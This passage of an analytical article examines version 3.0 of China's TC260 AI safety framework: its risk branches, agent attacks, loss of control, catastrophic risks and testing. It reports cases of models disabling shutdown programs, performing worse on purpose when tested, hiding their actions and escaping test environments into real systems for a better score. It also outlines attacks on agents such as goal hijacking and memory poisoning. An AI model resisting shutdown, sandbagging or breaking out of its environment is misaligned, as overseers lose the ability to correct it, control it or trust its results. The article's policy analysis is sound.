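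| | Robots and other AI with a body | Misread surroundings; physical accidents; harmful interaction with people; failures that spread through a group |
| | Cybersecurity | Easier attacks; defences that fall behind; attacks that agents start on their own |

The inherent branch has grown from 13 entries to 17, mostly because of new entries on data. One covers synthetic data, which AI generates for training other AI. If developers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models, rare cases disappear from the data and small errors build up. A medical model trained this way might become very good at recognizing common illnesses but worse at recognizing unusual ones.

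The entry on unreliable safeguards is more political. TC260 lists faults in both closed and open models. The maker of a closed model designs its safeguards alone, and outsiders can hardly audit the rules behind them, nor can users adjust them. With an open model, other people can remove or weaken the safeguards, and nobody can repair every copy at once. This criticism of open models is franker than anything about them in version 1.0. The criticism of closed models suits Chinese industry, since the leading American companies keep their models closed and Chinese developers have increasingly promoted open ones.

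Version 3.0 still classifies foreign restrictions on chips and software as an inherent risk. OhmyNews calls this the most notable clause in the document because it makes American export controls a safety risk in China's official classification. One summary suggests that version 2.0 moved flaws in chips to the application branch. If so, version 3.0 has moved them back.

Each of the four agent entries covers a different part of an agent. If a company gives an agent access to its email and bank account to pay suppliers, a criminal might steal the agent's login, trick it into pursuing a different goal, corrupt the payment software it uses, or plant a false account number in its memory. The company would need a different defence for each attack, so these entries are among the more useful parts of the new list.

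It is less clear why these are application risks. TC260 attributes some of them to limits in the design of an agent's reasoning, which sounds like an inherent flaw, and others to attacks, though version 1.0 classed attacks on AI systems as inherent risks. The new groups make more sense as a list of products that need watching: agents, robots and tools for hackers, in that order.

TC260 devotes about two pages of the Chinese text to derivative risks, compared with about six to application risks. The countermeasures for derivative risks take up about one page. The English version calls these risks "secondary" in the heading of the list and "derivative" in the heading of the countermeasures. OhmyNews reports that the document's list of risks also includes the constraints of carbon neutrality.

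### Loss of control as a present problem

Versions 1.0 and 2.0 described how AI might acquire resources and seek power in the future. In version 3.0, TC260 lists some of this behaviour among the ordinary flaws of models. The entry on unexpected behaviour warns that a model may break rules to finish a task, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, bypass safeguards, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities and refuse instructions.

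TC260 supports the entry with cases from industry reports. When told to shut down, some models changed or disabled the shutdown program and kept working. Others detected that they were being tested and performed worse on purpose or hid what they had done. Some broke out of their test environments and into real systems to get a better score.

TC260 doesn't name the models, but the last case resembles the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. The Straits Times attributes that intrusion to escaped OpenAI agents. A Chinese model also escaped in August, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute.

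The new entry clearly improves on the old one. It attributes the behaviour to the model's task, so nobody has to decide whether the model is self-aware. Testers can also check each item separately, for example by ordering a model to stop and seeing whether it does.

TC260 still places the possibility that AI might escape human control in the derivative branch. The framework therefore treats the behaviour as a technical flaw and the possible outcome as an effect on humanity. That gives developers something to work on now, but an agent that attacks a real server fits several entries at once, because it is behaving unexpectedly, its planning has gone wrong, and it has started a cyberattack on its own. If a company assigns these entries to different teams, each team could assume that another is dealing with the attack.

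TC260 moved resource acquisition into the new entry but not self-replication, which isn't in the four agent entries either. Self-replication probably remains with the escape scenario, where both earlier versions had it. That is an odd place for it, because researchers had shown models copying themselves in a laboratory well before models could break into outside systems to improve a test score.

An appendix on managing agents, about nine pages in Chinese and longer than the whole application branch, comes closer to the practical problem. OhmyNews reports that, under the appendix, organisations should give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, have a person approve high-risk actions, and, when they retire an agent, cancel its credentials and stop any processes still running. OhmyNews compares this to how a company hires, supervises and dismisses staff. Stopping leftover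 processes would help only against copies of the agent on the organisation's own machines.

The principle on preventing loss of control has changed in the same direction. It now begins with agents whose behaviour gets out of control and calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response.

### Weapons and catastrophic risks

Version 3.0 doesn't treat knowledge of weapons as a flaw in models, and none of its 17 entries on inherent risks mentions it. One entry on data says that knowledge from the training material stays hidden in a model's parameters and that an attacker may extract it. TC260's concern there is leaks of data and personal information, although a terrorist could extract instructions for a nerve agent in the same way.

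The OhmyNews commentary says the new list includes all the catastrophic risks that concern Americans. This suggests the weapons entry is still on the list, presumably in the application branch as before. However, the commentary describes the American concerns in terms of how powerful models are and doesn't mention nuclear, biological or chemical weapons by name.

The cybersecurity group at least combines two risks that version 1.0 had separated. Its first entry covers both an unskilled attacker who gives a model orders in plain language and one who builds an autonomous cyber weapon, so readers no longer have to guess how large an attack must be before it changes category.

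TC260's principles also include a new promise to study guidelines on AI's catastrophic risks that could win wide agreement. The table of contents still has no separate category for such risks. To agree on guidelines, China and other countries would first have to decide which risks count as catastrophic. TC260 could then mark those risks on its own list.

### Grading and testing in version 3.0

In version 3.0, TC260 still grades risks by the application, the level of intelligence and the scale of use, as it did in version 2.0. OhmyNews lists a five-level scale among the additions in version 3.0, although version 2.0 already had one. According to CCTV News, version 3.0 puts more emphasis than its predecessors on matching measures to the level of risk. But because the factors are the same, a dangerous model with few users could still get too low a grade and therefore measures that are too weak.

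Version 3.0 also has a section on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under supervision. These are unrelated to the closed test environments, also called sandboxes, that models have escaped from. According to OhmyNews, the framework sets conditions for entering a regulatory sandbox and for exempting companies from liability. A hospital might accept an experimental diagnostic agent on these terms, but its patients would want to know who pays if the agent makes a mistake.

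Li Yangchun, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, told CCTV News that testing should continue throughout a system's life and change with the technology. Companies would assess themselves, outside organisations would verify the results, and regulators would do spot checks. This is stricter than a single test before release. Outside verification is the important part, because companies have an interest in passing their own tests.

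Many of those tests don't exist yet. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, said in the same report that China urgently needed regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of models' safeguards. Tang Ning, of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance, suggested that users and security companies could write standards together, some of which could later become national standards. Poisoned data and backdoors have been on TC260's list since 2024, but two years later companies still couldn't expect routine outside testing for either.
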